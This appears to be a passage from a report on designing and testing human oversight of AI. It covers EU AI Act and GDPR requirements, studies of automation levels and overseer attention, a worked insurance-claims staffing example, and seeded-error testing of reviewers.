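Even a well-paid overseer with real authority may stop caring about the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer, which they later judged inefficient. Some said they felt useless, bored or tired.

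The participants then designed interfaces they would have preferred. Two of the four groups left out any button for accepting or rejecting a single test, so that reviewers wouldn't go back to marking each one. That may suit an overseer who only samples the AI's work, but not the window company, where somebody has to approve each quote.

Faas and colleagues combined what they heard with SMART, a general model of good work, to produce twelve considerations in five groups. The last column applies them to the window company.

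| Quality of the work | Considerations | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | Mix awkward windows with standard ones and show which corrections prevented a remake |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's own role; feedback | List the AI's usual mistakes, state whether the job is to check the price or recalculate it, and report every window that didn't fit |
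| Autonomy | Choice of timing; choice of method | Let estimators order their own queue, within the day's deadline |
| Relationships | With other overseers; with the people affected; with the AI | Discuss difficult quotes once a week and pass on customers' reactions, but don't give the AI a human personality |
| Tolerable demands | No overload; no conflict between roles | Limit the number of quotes per person and keep estimators out of the sales targets |

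The advice about personality goes against what some participants wanted, since they gave the AI a human name or the appearance of a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that people who treat an AI as a colleague may rely on it too much.

The workshops recorded what people wanted but did not test whether the new designs helped them find more errors. Overseers who choose their own cases may pick the ones they enjoy and correct mistakes in only one direction. One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students, while another enjoyed looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and reasoned that extra marks do no harm. An estimator may likewise prefer finding overcharges to finding prices that are too low, so the company should assign some cases at random.

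### When an intervention should change the system

If an estimator corrects the same mistake every week, changing the AI could remove that work. Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which changes what a system does in one case or for a limited time, from an emergency stop, which shuts it down, and from reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. He calls a system's support for temporary changes "intervenability".

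Herrmann's example is the automatic brakes on lorries, which can react needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the brakes off at junctions and forget to switch them back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system briefly. The system then restarts by itself and signals that it has. If drivers press the button at every junction, somebody should change how the brakes behave there.

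An automatic restart is safe only if the reason for the intervention goes away by itself, as it does once the lorry has passed the junction. The hotel's prices shouldn't unfreeze automatically after an hour if nobody has found out why a room was priced at £1.50.

Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. Rejecting one result needs little planning. Changing a threshold for future cases requires predicting its other effects, and changing several connected processes is harder still. This ranking gives an organisation a sensible way to divide authority. For example, every clerk at the hotel could reject a price, while only the revenue manager could change the pricing rule.

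To learn from interventions, the hotel has to record what the AI proposed, what the clerk did, why, and how it turned out, because a count of interventions doesn't show whether they helped. Suppose clerks raised the AI's price on 18 of the last 20 conference weekends. If the rooms sold out anyway, the hotel should probably change the rule. If many rooms stayed empty, the AI may have been right and the clerks should intervene less.

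Herrmann's concept is still largely untested. He found individual features that fit it, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete interface to study.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists these uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Using AI for window quotes or room rates would not normally count as high-risk, but using it to rank applicants for an estimator's job at the window company would.

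Article 14 sets out the requirements for overseeing a high-risk system. It distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it.

| Clause | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | A recruiter can see and change a ranking before rejecting anyone |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The recruiter looks for discrimination as well as clerical errors |
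| 14(3) | Safeguards match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The instructions tell the employer to review a sample of rejected applicants |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that it handles career breaks badly |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the temptation to accept the top of the list |
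| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of success |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter invites someone the system ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | They can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Rejection emails stop and applications stay open |
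| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | Two people compare the images |

The items in Article 14(4) apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so not every system needs all of them. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

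Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly covers what providers must build. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An employer who trains a recruiter but won't let her overrule the AI system's ranking of candidates therefore fails in this duty.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles, but almost nothing about intentions. For example, the articles do not mention paying a recruiter by the number of applications she clears, although a court could still decide that such a recruiter doesn't provide effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14(4) for mixing a concrete requirement for a stop button with a vague requirement to understand the system. The article singles out automation bias among many psychological problems and never mentions the system's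 input, which may be what an overseer most needs to see, as the example of the estimator without access to the survey shows.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as certain machines and medical devices, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and reports that the oversight duties for the listed uses stayed the same.

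Systems already in use before a cut-off date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but that date was set before the law was amended, so a company hoping to rely on the exemption should check the amended law.

There is still little official guidance on how to carry out oversight. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties among the Commission's plans for 2026, but final versions don't appear to have been published. The May draft covers only which systems count as high-risk, and it isn't binding.

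In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission has also asked for comments on a questionnaire. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use credit scoring, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and describe in it how they will carry out oversight. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 two of the Commission's advisory groups called for "meaningful human oversight" in a statement that is advisory and creates no duties.

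### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

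Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign each refusal. The employee should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (Case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and the bank made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could escape Article 22 of the GDPR because it didn't grant loans, while the bank couldn't explain how the score was produced.

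The judgment doesn't set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Agreement between loan officers and the score is weak evidence that they draw on it strongly, because a careful officer will often agree with a good score. The bank could learn more by having officers decide some applications before they see the score. If they regularly change their decisions to match it, they are probably drawing on it strongly.

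Baum and Laux contrast Article 22, which as worded depends on whether a person took part in the decision, with Article 14, which requires that a person be able to oversee the system effectively. The 2018 guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment narrow this gap, since under both, what the person actually contributes matters. But the two laws can still require different things of the same bank. A loan officer who really decides each application may satisfy Article 22 without noticing that the scores treat one group of applicants unfairly. Noticing that requires comparing many applications, and a loan officer with a lending target is a poor choice for that job.

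### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong party

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 of them and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. A government agency can then adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who checks it, so the policy makes the algorithm look acceptable without improving it. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show that the proposed oversight works, before they put it into service.

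Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they argue that people do sometimes catch a machine's errors and that it makes little sense to reject oversight before defining when it is effective. This is a fair defence of oversight in general, though it doesn't help an agency that has no evidence about its own staff.

The design of the AI Act provides a better reply to Green's objection. Oversight is one of several requirements, alongside risk management and data governance, so an overseer can't legally make up for a system that fails the others. The draft guidelines also close the loophole that Green's argument would predict. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that adding a human doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Green's objection still has force against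 any rule that requires only a person's presence, and against Article 14 if regulators accept a job description and a training certificate as proof that oversight is effective.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about what happens to the overseer after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the Air France crash.

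The Tempe crash also fits Elish's description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although the company had removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's argument doesn't show that the operator was blameless, since an attentive operator would have had time to respond, but it does raise the question of why only she was prosecuted.

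Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. A person who lacks any of them is not responsible for preventing a harm, and several people can share responsibility if each has all three. These conditions identify who deserves blame but can't ensure that the right people are blamed. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

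Before the system goes live, an employer can write down what the overseer can see, what she may stop, how many cases she handles and who is responsible for each limit. This makes it less likely that she will be blamed unfairly. If the badly measured window doesn't fit, the company can ask why a sales manager was free to promise a price nobody had checked, as well as why the estimator approved it.

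## Choosing and combining designs: direct comparisons and a worked case

Someone who has listed the ways an AI could fail in a job still has to choose between approval, supervision and manual practice, or combine them. No experiment seems to compare all three on how well people intervene. In the closest studies, people do the same task with different amounts of automation, and researchers then make the automation fail.

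### When more automation fails

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI, that left some of them more control over the decisions than others. Students were generally less aware of the situation when the system did more of the deciding, and those who were less aware took longer to decide what to do after it failed. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that students had been taking in decisions passively instead of working them out. The loss they reported was in speed, which matters more to a hotel clerk with three minutes to act than to an estimator who has until the next morning.

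Kaber and Endsley (1997) compared ten levels of automation in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, and needed a strategy because there were too many to eliminate them all. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both watched the screen, proposed strategies, chose one and carried it out. In half of the ten-minute trials, the computer handed full control to the student three times, for a minute each time.

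The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies, so more automation didn't always improve results, even while the automation was working.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments, including these two. For each, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and checked how closely that order matched the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if the orders match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

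| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but make recovery worse. The team calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The averages show how consistent the pattern was but not how large, because a slight difference counted as much as a huge one if both were statistically significant. Of the nine experiments that measured recovery, five found that it got worse with more automation, one found that it got better, and three, including the experiment with the coloured boxes, found little or no trend. The team tested only for a decline (p = 0.03), and a test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.06. There is therefore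 some evidence that recovery gets worse with more automation, but it is not strong.

Onnasch and colleagues also concluded that recovery suffers most when automation moves from analysing information to choosing what to do. For the six experiments that included this shift, they report a tau of −0.90 for recovery, but only two of the six measured recovery, and members of the same team ran both. An organisation could still try the idea cheaply, for instance by having the AI assemble a file and point out contradictions in it while a person makes the decision.

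### Whether this applies to experts and current AI

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that these results provide little evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and was the only one of the four to measure recovery. It found no trend.

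They also doubt that designers can rank real systems by how automated they are. Several airlines taught their pilots a fixed ranking of automation levels and then dropped it, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order. An office that uses AI to read documents, suggest payments and write letters is hard to rank for the same reason.

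Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence came from an experiment with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator, reported in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They had not originally planned it as a test of the lumberjack effect. Eight crews followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support while a valve failed to close. Crews with more support handled the fault no worse and scored better on a questionnaire about which readings mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

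Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the computer support still worked when the valve failed. Support designed for managing faults might well help people when it is working. They added that eight crews was a small sample, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that knowing which readings matter is different from knowing what they currently show. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so after the first it was probably expecting another.

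The reply shows that the nuclear experiment didn't disprove the effect, but it provides no new evidence that the effect occurs in experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question is still open. Even in partially automated driving, which many researchers have studied, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether automation changes drivers' workload or how often they look away from the road.

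The meta-analysis measured how well people recovered when automation broke down completely and they had to do the whole task by hand. Current language models more often fail by giving a wrong answer that looks right. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when the window company's quoting system is down than when it misreads a measurement.

Most participants had also only just learned the task, so they had no long-held skill to lose. Their trouble probably came from losing track of the situation. Years of working with AI could make recovery worse by eroding skill, or better by teaching people how the AI tends to fail. The experiments are a good reason to expect people to become somewhat less able to intervene as automation increases, but an office can't use their figures to predict by how much.

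### Three ways of working with the same AI

People given the same AI and the same instructions can also take on very different roles. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. Each had to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade the chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and found three working styles.

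Sixty per cent of the consultants were "cyborgs", who talked to the AI throughout, gave it parts of the problem and argued with its answers. Another 14% were "centaurs", who ran the analysis themselves and used the AI for specific tasks, such as explaining a method or improving their draft. The remaining 27% were "self-automators", who gave the AI the data and instructions and accepted its output with few or no changes.

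Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its work, but it confidently defended a wrong answer and convinced them. Arguing with an AI is therefore a weaker check than working out part of the answer independently.

Candelon and colleagues also say that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business, cyborgs got better at using AI while keeping their existing expertise, and self-automators improved in neither area. These claims need more caution than the results on accuracy. The article describes no later test without AI, and a single task is too short to show that someone's expertise has declined. There were also only about 34 centaurs (14% of 244 consultants), and because the consultants chose their own styles, the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with.

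The experiment still shows a problem with approval, because a self-automator who accepts the first answer and a cyborg who accepts the tenth may leave the same record of an accepted output. If an employer wants people to work as centaurs, it should give them part of the analysis to do themselves, since a general instruction to stay in the loop allows all three styles.

### Full automation with a safe fallback

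For some failures, an organisation shouldn't rely on a person stepping in. It can let the system run unattended and have it move to a safe state when an automatic check fails. For example, Aurora's truck pulls off the freeway, and the hotel's pricing system restores yesterday's prices. People deal with the problem afterwards, when they have time.

Endsley gives a good reason for this design in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over, which she calls the automation conundrum. A company that keeps improving its AI may therefore be weakening its human backup, and a fallback that needs no human avoids this problem.

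Afroogh and colleagues would reserve autonomous AI for simple, low-risk tasks. That is sensible for most office work but too strict for emergency braking, where a person would often react too late. For complex, high-risk decisions, they suggest that a person lead and the AI critique their work, which keeps the person doing the analysis. They also see no justification for people working without AI, because that wastes a useful resource, but this overlooks the value of practising without it.

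A fallback works only if the system detects that something is wrong, so it won't trigger when an AI confidently refuses a valid insurance claim. Waiting must also be safe for the people affected. An insurer loses no money today by holding a claim, but the customer may be without a roof while they wait.

| | Approving each output | Supervising with a stop control | Regular manual practice | Full automation with a safe fallback |
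|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's role** | Accepts, changes or rejects each output before it takes effect | Watches a running system and stops or corrects it | Does some of the work unaided | Sets limits, handles held cases and reviews results later |
| **Interface** | Source documents beside the output | Current state, next action, known limits, early warnings and a safe stop | AI's answer hidden until the person has recorded their own | Automatic checks, a queue of held cases and a log |
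| **Training** | The underlying work and the AI's usual mistakes | Recognising failures and rehearsing takeovers | Varied cases with quick feedback | Handling held cases without the AI |
| **Main cost** | Reading time for every output | Paying for attention that people rarely need to act on | Slower work, and sometimes worse results | Engineering, and delays for held cases |
| **Main failure** | Person approves a plausible mistake | Person notices or acts too late | People practise too rarely, or practise the wrong part | System doesn't detect its own failure |
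| **Evidence on intervention capacity** | People often miss planted errors; little evidence on long-term skill | Many studies find slow takeovers and missed failures, but few test experts or office work | Short manual spells helped monitoring in one experiment but not another; colonoscopy studies conflict | Reduces the need for quick intervention but does nothing to maintain the ability |

Most jobs need more than one of these designs, because each leaves a different failure uncovered.

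### A claims office with 1,000 claims a day

Suppose an insurer's AI reads 1,000 claims a day, decides whether to pay each one and works out how much. Without the AI, a claims handler takes 20 minutes per claim to do the same work.

The simplest safeguard is for a handler to approve every decision. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours a day. If a handler can do seven hours of casework a day, the office needs eight handlers.

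It could instead combine three kinds of work:

| Work | Claims a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the 10% of claims that a rule escalates | 100 | 12 | 20.0 |
| Audit 2% of the other 900 | 18 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Work some of those 900 blind alongside the AI | 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
| **Total** | | | **36.9** |

This takes about 37 hours and needs six handlers, with five hours a day to spare for training and absences.

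Which design leaves fewer mistakes depends on how well people check. Suppose the AI gets 40 of the 1,000 claims wrong, and 24 of those are among the 100 escalated claims. With 12 minutes or more, a handler catches 80% of the mistakes in the claims they review. With three minutes, they catch 30%, because they can confirm that a payment matches a repair estimate but not that the estimate is reasonable. In both cases, they wrongly change 1% of correct decisions.

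By the approval formula, handlers who check every claim catch 12 mistakes a day but add almost 10, leaving about 38 wrong decisions, barely fewer than the AI alone would make. In the combined design, they catch 19 mistakes among the escalated claims and about one more through the audit and blind work. They add about one, so 21 wrong decisions remain. This design also takes 13 fewer hours than checking every claim.

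**Escalation** gives a person time to decide the claims most likely to be wrong. Almost a quarter of the escalated claims contain a mistake, so handlers have a reason to read them closely. But the 900 claims that the rule lets through contain 16 mistakes a day, and nobody sees most of them. The rule should therefore be based on more than the AI's confidence. The office could escalate every large payment and every proposed refusal, since a customer whose claim the AI wrongly refuses may give up. In the EU, data protection law may also require a person to have a real say in refusals.

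The **audit** can find errors that the rule misses, but it is slow. Suppose a software update makes the AI underpay one in 50 of the unescalated claims, or 18 customers a day. A daily audit of 18 random claims has only a 30% chance of including an underpaid claim on the first day. After five days the chance is 84%, but by then the AI has underpaid 90 customers. An auditor may also take the first underpaid claim for an isolated mistake, so they should search for similar claims before closing the file. The office can then pay the customers what it owes them.

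**Blind work** keeps handlers able to decide claims themselves and shows the office how good their unaided decisions are. If the office picks the 40 claims at random from the 900, they also act as a second audit, and the chance that handlers see at least one underpaid claim on the first day rises from 30% to 69%. A forged invoice could still fool both the handler and the AI. Ordinary claims won't prepare anyone for a major flood, so the office needs old flood cases for practice.

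Forty blind claims a day is a lot of practice. Each of the six handlers would do almost seven, taking over two hours, whereas the window estimators did two unaided quotes a month. The office may want this many if it handles 20 types of claim, because each handler would then see each type about once every three days. If unaided results hold steady, it could try 20 blind claims a day and save almost seven hours. Dropping the blind work would save 13 hours, but the loss of skill might go unnoticed until the AI failed.

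None of this work stops a sudden failure in time. The office could send payments at the end of the day rather than immediately, and hold them automatically if the total is far above normal. A handler would then have a few hours to find out why, and could cancel the payments if necessary. This would protect the insurer from paying too much, but the office would need a separate alarm for a sudden rise in low payments or refusals.

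If the AI goes down, doing all 1,000 claims by hand would take 333 hours a day. Six handlers have 42 hours, enough for 126 claims, and the eight handlers in the approval design could do only 168. With either team, the office needs a fallback that holds ordinary claims, tells customers about the delay and sends urgent claims to handlers. If 100 claims a day are urgent, six handlers can decide them in 33 hours, provided they can still work without the AI.

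The backlog also creates work after the AI comes back. If it is down for three days and handlers complete 126 claims a day, about 2,600 claims will be waiting. The rule would escalate around 260 of them, adding 52 hours of work to the normal load.

Some claims may not need a person to handle them. If a travel policy pays a fixed £50 for a flight delayed by more than three hours, the system can check the airline's records and pay, or hold the claim if the records are missing. A small audit is enough because a mistake costs little and the office can correct it later.

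### What would change the choice

The result depends most on how many mistakes a handler catches in three minutes and how many the escalation rule finds. The table varies these one at a time and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Design | Hours a day | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 40 |
| Approve all, handlers catch 30% | 50 | 38 |
| Approve all, handlers catch 50% | 50 | 30 |
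| Approve all, handlers catch 80% | 50 | 18 |
| Combination, rule finds 60% of mistakes | 37 | 21 |
| Combination, rule finds 30% | 37 | 30 |
| Combination, rule finds 10%, as chance would | 37 | 36 |

With a rule that finds 60% of mistakes, requiring approval for every decision leaves fewer wrong decisions than the combination only if handlers catch more than about 71% of mistakes in three minutes. Very experienced radiologists caught less than half of the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, so the office shouldn't assume its handlers can catch that many. But claims may be easier to check than mammograms. If handlers catch 80%, approval prevents almost four more mistakes a day than the combination. At £20 an hour, the extra 13 hours cost about £260, so approval is worth it if an average mistake costs more than about £70.

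A weak rule can also make approval the better choice. If the rule finds only 10% of mistakes and handlers catch half of them in three minutes, approval leaves 30 wrong decisions and the combination leaves 36.

The combination stops saving time if the rule escalates more than about 17% of claims, or if an escalated claim takes 20 minutes instead of 12. An office that plans to escalate every refusal should therefore first check what share of claims it refuses.

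The number of mistakes also matters less if a few cost far more than the rest. If one missed mistake in an injury claim could cost £100,000, the office should escalate all injury claims, however confident the AI is. Escalating another 50 claims a day would bring the combination to about 47 hours, still slightly less than approving everything.

If a much better AI got only five claims a day wrong, three-minute approval would raise the number of wrong decisions to about 13. The combination would lower it to four and cost about £740 a day in wages. Preventing one mistake a day might not justify that expense, so the office could escalate fewer claims and keep the audit and some of the blind work. It would still need people who can handle urgent claims when the AI is down.

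## Testing whether people can still intervene

The claims office's plan relies on a guess that handlers catch 80% of the mistakes in the claims they review. If they catch only 40%, about 31 wrong decisions a day remain instead of 21. The office can measure the catch rate, but each part of intervention capacity needs a different test. Planting errors in claims shows whether handlers notice mistakes, and having them work some cases without the AI shows whether they can judge a claim. Surprise drills measure how quickly they can take over, and having them actually stop the system shows whether they have the authority to intervene.

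### What override rates and review times hide

Most offices can already count how often reviewers change the AI's output. Suppose handlers used to change 20 of every 100 escalated claims and now change about 10. Either the AI has improved or the handlers have stopped reading closely.

| Per 100 escalated claims | Before | Better AI | Less attentive handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the AI | 24 | 12 | 24 |
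| Share of mistakes that handlers catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Claims that handlers change, including needless changes | 20.0 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistakes that get through | 4.8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |

The override rate is almost the same in the last two columns, but six times as many mistakes get through when the handlers' attention has slipped as when the AI has improved. The office can distinguish the two cases with seeded errors because it knows how many it planted. Out of 50, handlers would catch about 40 if the AI had improved and about 20 if their attention had slipped.

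The office can then also estimate how often the AI is wrong. If people change a share *o* of outputs, and *c* and *f* have the same meanings as in the approval formula, the AI's error rate is:

*e* = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

With *o* at 10.4% and *f* at 1%, a catch rate of 80% implies that the AI gets 12% of escalated claims wrong, while a catch rate of 40% implies 24%. These estimates hold only if people catch real mistakes about as often as seeded ones.

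Review times are also hard to interpret. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A manager might have mistaken the faster reviews for carelessness, or the reviewers' confidence for better accuracy.

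*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect during review, after review but before release, or after release. If overrides fall while late discoveries rise, reviewers are probably missing more defects. This check uses real mistakes, but it is slow, and it never counts a wrongly refused claim if the customer accepts the refusal.

### How many seeded errors an office needs

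If handlers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so an office that requires 80% has not quite shown that it meets that standard.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. Handlers who miss 5% of errors would still have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 seeded errors in a test (0.95⁶⁰), so a perfect score on 60 doesn't let the office confidently rule out a miss rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* seeded errors with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

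Results for one person are much less certain. A handler who catches only 55% of mistakes on average has a 5% chance of catching five out of five.

The six handlers could each receive ten seeded errors a month. That would give the office 60 results, enough to estimate a team catch rate near 80% to within about ten percentage points. The seeds would make up less than 3% of the month's escalated claims and take 12 hours to review. But a team average can hide one handler's low catch rate. If five handlers catch 95% and one catches 35%, the average is still 85%, so the office should also add up each handler's results over six months.

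Small declines take many more seeded errors to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share caught, the office needs about 200 seeded errors before the fall and 200 after it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 40% takes about 25 in each period.

The office also has to count how often handlers change claims that were already correct, because a handler who rejected every claim would catch every seeded error. It can do this by mixing in claims that a senior handler has confirmed as correct.

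What the test measures also depends on where the office plants the errors. Planting them only in escalated claims tests just the handlers. To test the whole design, the office has to plant them among all 1,000 claims before the escalation rule runs. The rule finds 60% of mistakes and handlers catch 80% of those, so the handlers would score 80% while the system catches only about half of all mistakes.

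### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have seeded errors for years through threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the security officer learns right after responding that the threat was fake. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who detect less than a minimum share of these fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

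In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where officers detected 88% of the fake threats. They asked 51 officers to rate the realism of 600 of the images, deliberately including extra images that had been missed. After adjusting for this, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

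Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates the share of real threats officers would find. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on fake threats also do better in a separate certification test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners in the field. This extreme result came from a different kind of test, so it doesn't show how much fake images inflate the hit rate, but it is a good reason not to treat an 88% hit rate as proof of security.

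An office can check whether its seeded errors are realistic by showing a colleague 20 pairs of mistakes, each with one seeded error and one real error from the past, and asking which is which. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high means the seeded errors are recognisable.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

Seeding errors also changes the task by making them more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

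Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) emphasize attention more in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Either explanation suggests that reviewers who know the work well may still miss rare mistakes, in which case teaching them more about it won't help much.

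Seeding errors into the work people check might help them catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the original Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and showed them where it was.

In a later experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. A claims office that seeds only wrong amounts may therefore not make its handlers any better at spotting wrongful refusals. The failures that Bahner and colleagues used in training had a similarly narrow effect.

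These were simple visual tasks, and nobody knows how far the results apply to reading documents. Seeding also may not be the best way to catch more errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that inserting cases with known answers did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each image.

If seeding errors makes people more watchful, a test can overstate how well they usually catch mistakes. Suppose the window company's AI gets 1% of its 120 daily quotes wrong, or 1.2 a day. Planting ten errors a day during an annual test week would make mistakes more than nine times as common, and estimators may do much better than they will the week after. Planting one a day all year would make mistakes less than twice as common. The company would still collect 50 results in ten weeks, as many as in the test week, and they would show how estimators perform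 in their normal working conditions.

Feedback can help or harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more inclined to answer "nothing there" when they learned the result of every case, probably because nearly every result confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra displays, and students who received it were more accurate overall. An office should therefore tell reviewers promptly about seeded errors they missed, but it needn't confirm each correct approval.

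### How well people catch errors by language models and agents

Few studies have directly measured whether people can still intervene, and the results are mostly discouraging. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

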